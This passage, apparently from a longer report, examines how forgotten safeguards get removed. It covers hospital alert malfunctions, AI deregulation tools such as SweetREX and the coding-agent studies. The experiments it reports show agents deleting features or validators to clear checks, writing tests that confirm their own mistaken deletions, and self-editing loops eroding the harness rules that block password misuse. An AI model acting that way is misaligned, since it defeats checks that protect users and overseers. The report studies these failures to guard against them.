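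A high dismissal rate does not show which alerts are useless. Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) report in *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* that clinicians override or ignore about 90 per cent of alerts for justifiable reasons, such as irrelevance or poor timing. But like the payout hold, an alert that doctors rightly dismiss 95 times in 100 might still prevent a serious injury in one of the other five.

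### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

One way to test an alert is to switch it off and see whether anybody complains. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) found that Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had done this twice by accident.

The first alert concerned amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that often disturbs the thyroid gland. If a patient had taken it for at least a year and had no recent thyroid test, the alert suggested ordering one. In November 2009, somebody changed the drug's internal code from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which still checked for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients had the new code, but were not due an alert until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault therefore had no visible effect for the first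 year, and then the number of alerts slowly fell as new patients replaced old ones. Wright found the fault in February 2013, when he tried to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear. The hospital fixed it the next day.

The researchers then drew a graph for each of the 201 active alerts in the same system. They found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had not appeared for 850 days, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Somebody had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake. Neither condition specified a value to match, so the software treated both as false and did not show the reminder.

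Two other faults produced too many alerts. The table gives the researchers' estimates, which compare each faulty period with the pattern on normal days.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | A new code for the drug | Over three years | 9,774 missing alerts |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Two conditions added to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts |
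| Reminders across the whole system | A tidy-up of the code during an upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart patients | A faulty drug database | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Doctors quickly reported the extra alerts, including one that suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. They were less likely to report missing alerts. If the hospital had deliberately switched off the thyroid or lead alert and waited for complaints, it would probably have concluded that the alert was waste.

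Pruning rules by usage would have led to a similar mistake. A tool that looked for idle rules in 2010 would have found that the lead reminder never appeared, and might have proposed deleting it, even though the reminder was a safeguard that needed repair. Reviewers should check that a rule still works before treating its inactivity as a sign of waste.

The study is strong evidence that a safeguard can disappear unnoticed for years, but Wright and colleagues did not measure whether any patient came to harm. The number of patients affected was much smaller than the number of missing alerts, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient and some doctors would have ordered the tests anyway.

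The hospital's records did little to explain the faults. Engineers were supposed to log every change to a rule, and the reason for it, in a separate database, but that database listed no changes to the lead reminder since 2006. There was also an automatic log, but a software error had scrambled its history. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the two conditions, and never learned why someone had added them.

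The researchers also surveyed doctors in charge of computer systems at other American healthcare organisations. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users' reports. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

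### How Vanderbilt reviewed its alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has tried to cut alerts more carefully. Its Clickbusters programme recruited clinicians and other staff to review alerts, and awarded them points and prizes for their effect on the system, according to VUMC News (2022). The prizes could encourage careless deletion, as Meta's badge for deleting code might, but the programme's sponsors or a clinical committee had to rule on each change the volunteers recommended.

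*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, by McCoy, Russo and colleagues, describes how the programme first ranked groups of alerts by a burden score. The score added the number of times the alerts appeared to ten times the number of interruptive alerts that users overrode. The flu vaccination alerts appeared 39,740 times and users overrode 6,681 interruptive ones, so their score was 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, scored only 4,398.

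This score contains nothing about benefit, so it would be a terrible guide to deletion. Vanderbilt used it to help volunteers choose which alerts to examine and to help with the programme's scoring. A volunteer then followed ten steps, which included:

- looking through project records for the alert's history, the reasons for its design and the people who had worked on it
- reading the comments of users who had overridden it, and asking frequent recipients what they thought
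- checking the current medical evidence
- discussing proposed changes with clinical leaders
- making only one or a few changes at a time, and keeping the old version in case the hospital needed to restore it

The steps are close to what Chesterton wanted from his reformer, but the reviewer also asks what the alert does now. McCoy and colleagues add that the status quo is not necessarily safe. A review could lead to a correction, a narrower alert or even a new one.

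Vanderbilt had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. In two three-month rounds, volunteers reviewed 84 of them and cut the weekly total by more than 70,000, or about 15 per cent. (VUMC News describes those 70,000 as interruptive alerts, but Vanderbilt had only 42,982 interruptive alerts a week before the reviews.) The hospital removed some alerts, changed others and left some alone because reviewers thought they already worked well.

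A fall in the number of alerts is a real change, unlike a list of proposals, but it does not measure whether patients became safer. The number would also fall if the hospital lost a lead reminder. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human review cut alerts by 9 to 35 per cent "with no untoward consequences". That is encouraging, but detecting a rare injury would require many patients or a long follow-up.

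### Using AI to suggest changes

A careful review takes a lot of staff time, and the easy improvements soon run out, so Vanderbilt researchers have tried using AI to find more. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how users would respond to an alert, then examined which facts about the situation led it to predict a dismissal. For example, if users nearly always dismissed an alert for one type of patient, the hospital might stop showing it for those patients.

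The method produced 96 suggestions that the researchers considered helpful. Together they could have eliminated an estimated 278,807 alerts, or 9.3 per cent of those in the data. A study of the effects on patient care was still under consideration when Medical Xpress (2024) reported the work.

The model learns from what users dismiss, so it could learn their mistakes. If busy staff on one ward regularly dismissed a useful warning, the model might suggest hiding it there. The researchers found that some dismissals came from problems with staffing, training or the way people worked. In those cases the hospital should fix those problems and keep the alert, so someone has to find out why users dismiss an alert before changing it. Many users leave a comment when they override an alert, and *Why do users override alerts?* explores using a language model to summarise those comments.

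The 2023 study tested whether ChatGPT could suggest improvements to alerts when given a description of their rules. It used seven alerts that had already been through Clickbusters. Five experts rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from people, without being told the source. ChatGPT produced nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions, but its suggestions averaged 2.7 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.5 for those from people. Only two of ChatGPT's suggestions scored high enough to be accepted without changes. One of its suggestions included "etanerfigut", a drug that does not exist.

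The researchers usually asked ChatGPT whether to add any exclusions, or cases in which the alert should not appear, which made it easy to get a suggestion backwards. For an alert that warns doctors against giving live vaccines to people with weakened immune systems, ChatGPT suggested excluding patients on chemotherapy or radiation. Excluding these patients from the vaccine makes sense, but adding them to the alert's exclusions would remove the warning for people who need it. The experts rated the suggestion as very useful but gave it only 2.6 out of 5 for acceptance without edits.

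That version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and current models would probably make fewer such errors. But the researchers did not give it the history of the alert or what had happened to patients, and a better model given the same information would lack these too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on clinical outcomes is unknown.

### SweetREX and the default of deletion

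President Trump created the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in 2025 to cut costs and regulations. DOGE proposed using an AI tool to screen 200,000 federal rules and help remove half of them by January 2026, according to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create 'delete list' of federal regulations* (2025). This target does not show that the government removed any rules.

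More detail emerged when Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained documents about a tool called SweetREX from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). DOGE had presented the tool there as a means of "regulation extermination", as FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports. The released guides and slides, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), set out the process:

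1. The tool compares each section of a regulation with the statutes that authorise it. It decides whether a statute requires the section and recommends that the department keep it, delete it or delete part of it.
2. Staff go through the recommendations in a spreadsheet and agree, disagree or exclude a section from the process.
3. The tool drafts the legal documents for the repeal, and lawyers edit them.
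4. If the public comments on the proposal, the tool groups the comments by argument. Staff choose which arguments to use, and the tool drafts the final rule.

Staff have the final say, but the instructions for reviewers favour deletion. The guide states that the proposed eliminations "are the default case". A reviewer who wants to keep a section despite the tool's advice should write three or four sentences explaining why it is essential, while deleting a section that the tool would keep takes only about one sentence of explanation. Reviewers who agree with a deletion and its stated reason don't need to explain anything, so agreeing is the easiest way to get through a long spreadsheet.

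The tool's main question is also narrow, because a rule can be lawful and useful even though no statute specifically requires it. Congress often tells an agency to achieve something, such as safe housing, and lets the agency decide on the rules. Similarly, no law requires the payout hold, but it stops thieves.

Some of the guide's nine further criteria go beyond the law. One is whether a regulation imposes costs that seem to outweigh its public benefits. But the slide about the model's inputs lists only statutes, which would not show how many accidents a rule has prevented or what a landlord spends to comply. The tool would have to judge benefits with even less evidence than the payments firm's agent, which had 90 days of records.

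### The case for and against

Supporters of such tools can point out that rules are easier to add than to remove, and that people have to obey obsolete ones until somebody repeals them. A small business may have no lawyer to tell it which requirements still matter. Officials rarely have time to compare thousands of sections with the statutes behind them, so a tool that does the first reading could allow a review that would otherwise never happen. DOGE claimed that its system would cut the time needed for rulemaking by over 90 per cent and free lawyers and policy staff for more valuable work.

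They can also defend the default of removing a rule unless somebody speaks up for it. If reviewers can keep a rule by doing nothing, useless rules will survive whenever reviewers are busy, as the unanswered proposals from Uber's flag remover show. Requiring somebody to defend each rule is one way to prevent this. It also has a democratic justification, because officials should not impose burdens that Congress never authorised. And staff could reject any recommendation to remove a rule they thought essential to the department's work, even if the tool had found no legal requirement for it.

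Critics doubt that staff would use that freedom well under pressure to delete. One person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that language models tend to adopt the outcome their users prefer, so instructions that favour deregulation will produce more proposed deletions. The guide derives its criteria partly from *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how far courts should accept agencies' readings of the law. A former Labor Department official thought a model could not feasibly make reasoned judgements about that decision. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) argues that AI has a record of making poor regulatory decisions that seriously affect people's lives.

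The former official also called DOGE's assumptions about reviewing public comments "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even for rules the department wanted to finish quickly. The designers may have misunderstood what the work involves. That is a more serious concern than the underestimate itself, which could mean that AI would save even more time than DOGE claimed.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the tool had made decisions on more than 1,000 sections of HUD's regulations. An employee told the newspaper that it had marked some correctly worded sections as misreadings of the law by their drafters. This account is some evidence of errors, but it does not give an error rate, and nobody has published a comparison with human reviewers, who also misread law.

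It is also unclear whether SweetREX changed any regulation. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether HUD had written or rescinded any rules because of it, and HUD did not answer questions about whether it had used the tool. The tool does not appear in the department's list of AI systems. Counting its recommendations as repeals would overstate its effect, and there is no basis yet for claiming that it has caused harm or saved public money.

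### Contracts in Washington and reports in San Francisco

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer, Sahil Lavingia, had built an AI tool to find contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if they did not seem to support patient care directly.

The tool read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so it could easily miss what a supplier did. It also valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. ProPublica found more than 2,000 contracts on the resulting list and confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research.

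A maintenance contract is easy to mistake for waste because people don't see the breakdowns it prevents. But the department could have had reasons other than the AI for the cancellations, and ProPublica did not measure harm to patients. Lavingia said he would never recommend that anyone simply do what his code suggested.

San Francisco gave AI the more limited job of finding passages, scattered across its huge municipal code, that require city officials to write regular reports. The city attorney, David Chiu, worked on this in 2025 with Stanford RegLab, a university research group that helps governments use data and AI. City lawyers and departments then considered whether each report was still useful.

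They found nearly 500 reporting duties, and Chiu proposed dropping or simplifying more than a third. One duty concerned newspaper racks that no longer stood on the city's streets. The changes were only proposals, because the elected Board of Supervisors had to decide on them.

This division of work suits the technology because a lawyer can check whether a passage requires a report by reading a paragraph. If the AI misses a reporting requirement, the city keeps writing one unnecessary report, and if it mistakes something else for a requirement, a person will probably notice. The people who write and read the report are better placed to answer the harder question of whether anyone needs it.

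The reports San Francisco chose to review were also fairly safe to cut. Useless reports waste staff time, and the city can usually restart a useful one if it drops it. Some reports work as safeguards, for example by revealing that an agency is using force more often, so somebody still has to ask who relies on them. A city would need much more evidence about harm before using the same method to cut fire regulations.

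Ohio has gone further with removal. State officials say an AI tool helped them cut about 2.2 million words of outdated and unnecessary material from the state's rules. Word count is a poor measure of success or danger, because deleting a long duplicate may change nothing, while deleting the word "not" could reverse a rule. SweetREX also measured eliminations by word count. Neither figure shows how many burdens were removed or whether any safeguards were lost with them.

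A 2026 bill in Congress would have AI review federal rules every year. Regular reviews could catch rules that no longer serve a purpose, such as those for a closed programme. But a rarely needed safeguard would also risk deletion every year, so recording why reviewers kept a rule would help the next reviewers.

### The duty to explain a repeal

An American agency cannot lawfully remove a regulation just because nobody remembers what it is for. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision about a rule that would have made carmakers fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically.

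The government's road safety agency rescinded the rule in 1981, before it took effect. Carmakers planned to fit almost all their cars with automatic belts that would be easy to detach. The agency argued that many people would detach them and that the rule might therefore bring little benefit for its cost. The Court held that this did not justify dropping the whole rule, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It also found that the agency had dismissed the benefits of automatic belts too quickly.

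The Court rejected the argument that repealing a rule should be as easy to justify as never making one. An agency that has adopted a rule has already concluded that it serves the law's purpose, so it must give a reasoned explanation when it changes its mind. Like Chesterton, the Court put the burden of justification on whoever wants to remove the rule. The case also shows that asking what a statute requires can mislead, because this statute told the agency to make cars safer without mentioning airbags.

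Agencies can still repeal old rules under this duty. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove the new policy better than the old one. The agency must explain more fully if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have come to rely on the old policy. An agency could repeal a rule about a closed programme with a short explanation.

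Supporters of deregulation fairly complain that the law makes it easier to keep a useless rule than to remove it, because an agency usually doesn't have to explain leaving one alone. The court's test also examines the agency's reasoning rather than whether the repeal will cause harm, so a well-explained repeal can still be a mistake. A bad repeal may survive if nobody sues.

SweetREX's default puts the burden on the other side, at least inside the department. A reviewer can approve a deletion without writing anything, and the tool then drafts the explanation that a court may later examine. DOGE promises in its slides that the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court". The flags might help if the question is whether a statute permits a rule. They would help much less if the agency had once found that the rule saved lives, because the tool's listed inputs do not include the records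 in which the agency explained that finding.

Agencies and their critics also disagree about when a repeal can skip public comment. Federal law normally requires an agency to invite comments before making or repealing a regulation, with an exception for good cause. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to use that exception to repeal rules they considered clearly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. Supporters see no point in consulting the public on a rule that cannot legally stand, but critics reply that a rule's legality is often disputed.

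Agencies can also learn the forgotten reason for a regulation from public comments. A retired inspector may remember the fire that led to it when nobody at the agency does. SweetREX's plan to group comments by argument could help staff get through thousands of near-identical letters, but the inspector's letter might be the only one of its kind. Staff would need to see it even if it fit none of the groups.

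## Experiments on AI coding agents and old code

A coding agent can delete a check in seconds without explaining why, whereas an agency has to explain a repeal. Experiments can measure how often agents make such changes badly, because researchers decide beforehand what should survive and then see whether it did. Six studies from 2026 tested AI models on updating, repairing or cleaning up code. None included a working but undocumented safeguard to see whether an agent would delete it, so they give only indirect evidence about cases like the payout hold.

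### When leaving the code alone works better

WordPress, the software behind many websites, uses the programming language PHP. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to update 100 files from a 2014 version of WordPress to PHP 8.3 without changing what the files did. The models saw one file at a time and could not run code. The researchers then tested the results with 630 checks that the models had not seen. For comparison, they ran the same checks on the original files and on the output of Rector, a tool that rewrites code according to fixed rules.

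| Version | Files passing every check | Working files broken | Faulty files fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Rector | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 58 | 33 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 38 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 40 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 51 | 1 |

Most of the damage came from unnecessary changes. Rector's rules flagged 511 outdated features in the files, but only 37 of them would fail or behave differently under PHP 8.3. The models broke between 36 and 60 per cent of the 73 working files that contained none of those 37 features.

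Doing nothing was not a good answer for every file, though. Of the 26 files that needed a change, 16 already failed at least one check. Four of the five models fixed six to nine of the 26 but broke five to seven others that had worked.

Many of the failures would have been easy to notice. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Codex each added a forbidden declaration to three files, which stopped PHP from loading them. Running PHP's syntax check and keeping the original whenever the new file failed would have raised Claude Sonnet 4's total to 67 and GPT-5 Codex's to 69. A total of 69 is the highest for any model, but it is still 14 below the total for leaving every file unchanged.

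Other failures were harder to spot. One old function returned an error object when it received a setting it did not support, and other parts of the program relied on that object. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed the function to throw an exception instead, which stops a program unless something catches it. A reviewer could easily mistake this for an improvement because, as with the payout hold, nothing in the file showed why the old behaviour mattered.

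Stronger models have since replaced all five, and an agent that could run the code would probably catch most of the loading failures. Mahmud and colleagues also chose files with many outdated features, and their request for "PHP 8.3 standards" may have encouraged optional changes, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's agents break old code. The comparison with the untouched originals is still useful, because without it 59 working files out of 100 might have looked like progress.

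Newer models also edit code that has nothing wrong with it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave the coding agent Claude Code five correct pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and told it to review them and fix any problems. Three models made 25 attempts each. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 16 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest, made unnecessary edits in 20 and deleted the new feature in the other five. Wynter did not test whether the smaller edits broke anything, but each gave a reviewer more to check.

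However, agents do not always make more unrequested changes than people. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, in 3,691 attempts by agents to fix bugs or add features in Java projects. None of the tasks was mainly about refactoring, but 21 per cent of the agents' attempts included some, compared with 37 per cent of the human solutions to the same 128 problems. The comparison is uneven, because the human solutions had been accepted, while many of the agents' attempts failed.

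After adjusting for factors such as task difficulty and the size of the change, the researchers found that attempts with refactoring had 58 per cent lower odds of compiling. They found no significant difference in how often attempts with and without refactoring solved the problem. Refactoring that removed something, such as a parameter, was associated with better results on both measures, although only 114 attempts included this kind of refactoring. These are correlations, and an agent that misunderstands a problem may be more likely both to restructure the code and to break it.

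Tian and colleagues then asked two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge whether each piece of refactoring was necessary and safe, and to remove or repair any that was not. Gemini had also produced some of the original attempts. The share of attempts that compiled rose from 19 to 47 per cent among those Gemini revised, and from 20 to 30 per cent among those DeepSeek revised. But Gemini flagged 50 per cent of the attempts with refactoring as needing revision, while DeepSeek flagged 71 per cent. If models differ this much on whether a recent edit is necessary, a firm should be careful about accepting one model's judgement that an old rule is unnecessary.

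### Deletion as a shortcut

Wynter's main experiment used 25 other pull requests with planted defects. Many of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on one part of the program using code from another. The agent could remove such a defect either by making the new feature follow the rule or by deleting the feature.

Each model worked on every pull request five times alone and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that pointed out where the code broke a rule. CodeAssure also warned the agent if it had deleted a file that the pull request added. Wynter then repeated the CodeAssure runs without that warning. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature.

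| Model | Working alone | With CodeAssure | With CodeAssure but no deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 0 | 17 |

The experiment shows that an agent may treat deletion as a repair when its instructions mention only the problem. Fable working alone removed the defects in 80 per cent of its runs, but it produced a repair that compiled and kept the feature in only 45 per cent. A company that counted only the remaining defects would be impressed by the first figure, as the payments firm would be by its faster payouts. The agents were deleting new code, so the experiment does not measure how readily they delete old safeguards.

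Wynter's company sells CodeAssure. The checker already contained the rules that the planted defects broke, while agents working alone had to discover them. The agents with the checker also had different instructions and could make a second attempt. Comparing the last two columns is the fairest test of the deletion warning, because the instructions and the other findings stayed the same. Wynter wrote the scoring rules before the runs and published every outcome, but the agents' changes are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

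A later check of the repairs found something closer to a lost safeguard. In two of the Python pull requests, the new code included a validator, which checks data before the program accepts it, but the validator used code from a forbidden part of the program. In 21 repairs, the agent complied with the rule by deleting the validator and leaving the rest of its file. The original scoring had counted all 21 as successes, and CodeAssure's warning did not cover them because the file still existed.

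Unlike those validators, which were also new, the protection in the *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* experiments already existed. The researchers wrote 24 small programs with their own security checks and had models edit each one ten times in a row. In one case, the user asked for simpler code and the model removed a function called `validate_user_input`. Two security scanners reported no new weakness because the program still sent data to its database in a form that prevents a common type of attack.

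In this masked deletion, the database protection still worked, but the program had lost a check that might have mattered if somebody later changed how it built its queries. In another case, a model asked to improve performance made the program silently ignore errors, which could have hidden a fault.

One set of runs was fairly close to the payments agent's task. When GPT-4o was told to improve performance, 38 per cent of the ten-edit sequences ended with more weaknesses that a scanner could detect. The figure was 53 per cent when it was told to add features, and 29 per cent even when it was told to strengthen security. These figures are rough, because they average 41 per cent, while the paper gives an overall rate of 43.7 per cent for what should be the same sequences. GPT-4o is also an old model.

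In a separate comparison, the researchers used GPT-5-Nano to edit the programs and tested several ways to protect them. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the programs before and after the ten edits for security problems that scanners might overlook, such as missing checks. It found more of these problems after the edits in 12.5 per cent of sequences with no protection. The rate was 20.8 per cent when the system rejected any edit that added a weakness the scanner could detect, and 22.9 per cent when it rejected edits that failed the program's tests. With the full system, which also protected code that looked important for security, the rate was 2.1 per cent.

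The researchers suggest that a clean scan may encourage a model to make larger and riskier changes. But the percentages fit 96 sequences per method, which would mean 12 affected sequences with no protection and 20 with the scanner, and that difference could be chance. The fall to about two sequences with the full system is less likely to be chance. The rates all depend on an AI reviewer's judgement, although the researchers confirmed some examples by hand, including the deleted validation function.

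The full system has a feature that might help identify safeguards whose names don't explain their purpose. It starts from a list of sensitive operations, such as running a database command, and works backwards to find functions that check the data before it reaches them. The paper doesn't mention moving money as one of these operations. If the payments firm added its payout function to the list, the system might protect the hold even without a record of the fraud.

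### Telling obsolete code from needed code

An agent that never deleted anything would have avoided most of these failures, but it could not have cleaned up any code. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could remove code that really was obsolete. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and added it back to the current versions. They kept only the cases in which the old code made at least one set of tests fail, which left 200 tasks.

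An agent had an hour to find and remove the old code, which averaged 257 lines across about 16 files. It could not see the tests the researchers used to judge the result. The best of the seven models, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the tests in only 23 per cent of its tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did so in 21.5 per cent, and the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in 1 per cent.

Complete success is a demanding standard when the code is spread over so many files. Astra removed an average of 76 per cent of the obsolete lines, so it often succeeded in part. A partial clean-up may be good enough for harmless waste, but for something like Knight Capital's unused trading code, that would depend on which part the agent missed.

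All seven models also broke something that had worked, in a total of 115 runs, or about 15 per cent of those where the tests could have revealed it. In 72 of the 115, the agent also fixed some of the failing tests, so a reviewer who looked only for improvements would have found some.

An agent's own tests can hide this kind of mistake. In the explainshell project, Kimi K3 deleted a method that the current version still needed. It then wrote a test to confirm that the method was gone, and the test passed. The test was accurate, but it could only show that Kimi had carried out its own plan. Similarly, the payments agent could confirm that payouts no longer waited for a phone call.

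The researchers removed each project's history so that agents could not look up which lines were old. This makes the tasks harder than a clean-up in a well-kept project, but fairly close to one at a firm that has lost its records. The 15 per cent is a minimum, because it covers only damage that the existing tests could detect. It would not include deleting the payout hold, for example.

Log messages are more like the payout hold, because a program usually passes its tests without them. Programs write these messages to record what they are doing, and developers read them after a failure to find out what went wrong. Too many messages slow a program down and bury the useful ones. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automatically Pruning Logging Code with Coding Agents*, collected 387 cases in which developers had removed logging code from Python or Java projects. They gave agents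 the earlier version of the file and the aim of the change, but did not tell them what to remove or how much.

The researchers tested eight combinations of agent and model. At least 95 per cent of the output from each was valid code, but only 11 to 20 per cent matched the developers' choice of what to remove and left unrelated code alone. In 50 to 65 per cent of tasks, depending on the combination, agents removed logging that the developers had kept. In 39 to 54 per cent, they kept logging that the developers had removed. Agents made both mistakes in some tasks.

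In one case, the developers removed a warning about a missing security component because some systems normally lack that component. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the warning and removed messages about the Android version instead. The file alone did not show which situation was normal and which was worth reporting. When the researchers gave two of the agents the developers' notes and discussions, the share of exact matches rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points.

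Yuan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch is not necessarily an error, because another choice might have been just as good. They also did not check whether anybody later needed a message that an agent had deleted. The low match rates are therefore stronger evidence that agents struggle to infer what developers want than that they cause harm.

### Agents that keep too much

The RepoClean tasks included an instruction to clean up. To see what agents would do without it, the researchers gave three models 40 of the tasks with only a general request to repair the program. The table shows the average share of obsolete lines each model deleted and the average share of failing test files it repaired. A task scored zero for repairs if the agent broke any test file that had passed.

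| Model | Lines deleted, clean-up requested | Lines deleted, repair requested | Tests repaired, clean-up requested | Tests repaired, repair requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69.5% | 37.2% | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.7% | 32.7% | 64.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50.0% | 21.8% | 58.4% | 56.5% |

Deletion fell by 28 to 37 percentage points, while the repair scores changed much less. The agents made the tests pass with most of the old code still in place. This can be the right choice, since a developer who asks for a small repair may not want to review 250 deletions as well. But if every repair works around the obsolete code, the next engineer has to understand both the old code and the workaround.

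Agents sometimes kept too much even when the instructions asked for a clean-up. In a project called Jedi, DeepSeek found an obsolete method for saving an object's state. It kept the method and wrote a new one to restore the saved state, although the developers had managed without either. The agent may have assumed, like Chesterton, that somebody had a reason for the old method.

In 59 cases from the logging experiments, developers had replaced a log message with something else, such as an error that stops the program. The agents failed to target 69 per cent of the messages removed in these cases. Replacing a message is harder than deleting one because the agent has to work out what the program should do instead.

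Keeping old logging code can also do harm. vLLM, a program for running language models, had an option to stop it from logging users' requests. Two lines of code recorded each request in full even when this option was on, so a developer removed them. An agent that kept those lines to be safe would have exposed the information the option was supposed to protect. The researchers examined 735 removals by hand and found that developers had made 17 of them to protect sensitive information.

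Tian and colleagues describe two complaints from developers about agents that did far more than the task required. In one project, the task was to remove three lines of dead code, but the agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. In another, the agent only had to increase a time limit in a test. A developer told it that "defensive coding is not required in test code" and asked for the smallest possible change.

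Two anecdotes cannot show how common this is, but the second suggests how agents could make the problem of unexplained rules worse. If an agent adds a check out of habit and a reviewer accepts it, the project gains a rule that never had a purpose. A later reviewer could not easily distinguish it from a check that somebody wrote after an accident. The older models that Uhler and colleagues tested on puzzles showed the same tendency to add.

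Protecting safeguards from deletion can lead agents to keep too much. The full system in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* rejected 39 per cent of edits and completed only 77 per cent of the requested changes, whereas the unprotected model completed all. Some of the rejected edits would have removed important checks, but the researchers do not report how many were harmless. The system's strongest protections also have no expiry date, so an obsolete function could stay protected for a long time simply because its name begins with "validate".

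In these experiments, the instructions strongly affected which mistake an agent made. The same models deleted roughly twice as much obsolete code when asked to clean up, and Wynter's agents removed whole features when told to fix problems. If its instructions mention only speed, the payments agent has a reason to delete the hold but no reason to remove an obsolete check that takes a millisecond.

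### A more direct test

To test directly whether coding agents remove forgotten safeguards, researchers could build a payout program with 20 unexplained checks. Ten would each prevent a rare harm, and the other ten would look similar but prevent nothing. The researchers would then ask an agent to make payouts faster. Hidden tests would simulate the rare harms, once with any backup safeguards working and once with them switched off, because a working backup could hide the effect of deleting a check.

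The researchers would need to count both kinds of mistake: deleting safeguards and keeping useless checks. Suppose one agent deletes nine useless checks and one safeguard, while another deletes nine of each. RepoClean's deletion measure would give them the same score, because it counts only how much of the obsolete code was removed. An agent that deleted nothing would keep all ten safeguards but leave the payouts as slow as before.

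Researchers could explain each safeguard in a comment beside the code in some runs, and in others put the explanation in a separate folder or leave it out. If agents deleted far fewer safeguards with the comments, firms would have good reason to write more. If the comments made no difference, firms would do better to change the agent's instructions or limit what it could delete.

The agent should also be able to ask people questions. Wynter's agents worked without human involvement, and an experiment set up that way could make an agent look more reckless than it would be in a firm where people answered its questions. It could also miss cases where the agent has someone to ask and deletes the hold anyway.

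## Experiments on AI agents that edit their own rules

Some AI agents edit the text that guides them, including the rules meant to keep them safe. These rules are easier to study than old checks in a large program, because researchers can remove each one from an agent's harness and count how often harm follows. They can also test what happens when several rules guard against the same harm.

### How a change gets accepted

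In a typical self-improving loop, a model proposes a change to the prompts, notes or tool rules that make up the harness. The loop runs the old and new versions on the same batch of tasks, and an acceptance gate compares the results. If the new version passes, it replaces the old one, and the next proposal builds on it.

The simplest gate accepts any version that solves more tasks. In *Masked Erosion*, So and colleagues call this a greedy gate. If an agent solves 16 of 40 tasks with the old harness and 17 with the new one, the greedy gate keeps the change, even if the agent also misused somebody's password.

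A lead of one task can easily be luck, because a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In these experiments, a greedy gate accepted 36 to 40 per cent of edits that had no effect.

### Two safeguards that hide each other

In the password experiment described earlier, the label naming each note's owner and the rule that a password must match the requester's own were each enough to stop the agent from misusing another user's password. The table shows the misuse rate for an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash when the harness contained both safeguards, one or neither.

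| Rules in the harness | Runs with misuse |
|---|---|
| Owner label and matching rule | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% |
| Matching rule only | 0.8% |
| Neither | 69.2% |

Suppose the loop first deletes the owner label. Misuse rises from 0 to 0.8 per cent, well below the researchers' 5 per cent limit for a protected harness. This is a masked deletion, because the matching rule still blocks the harm. If the loop then deletes the matching rule, misuse rises to 69.2 per cent.

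A gate based on observed harm would probably miss the first deletion. A batch of 40 tasks contained about four password traps, each with a 0.8 per cent chance of misuse, so the chance of seeing any misuse in a batch would be 1 − 0.992^4, or about 3 per cent.

So and colleagues measure what the first deletion takes away with a formula for the margin:

m(T) = min { |T ∖ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > τ }

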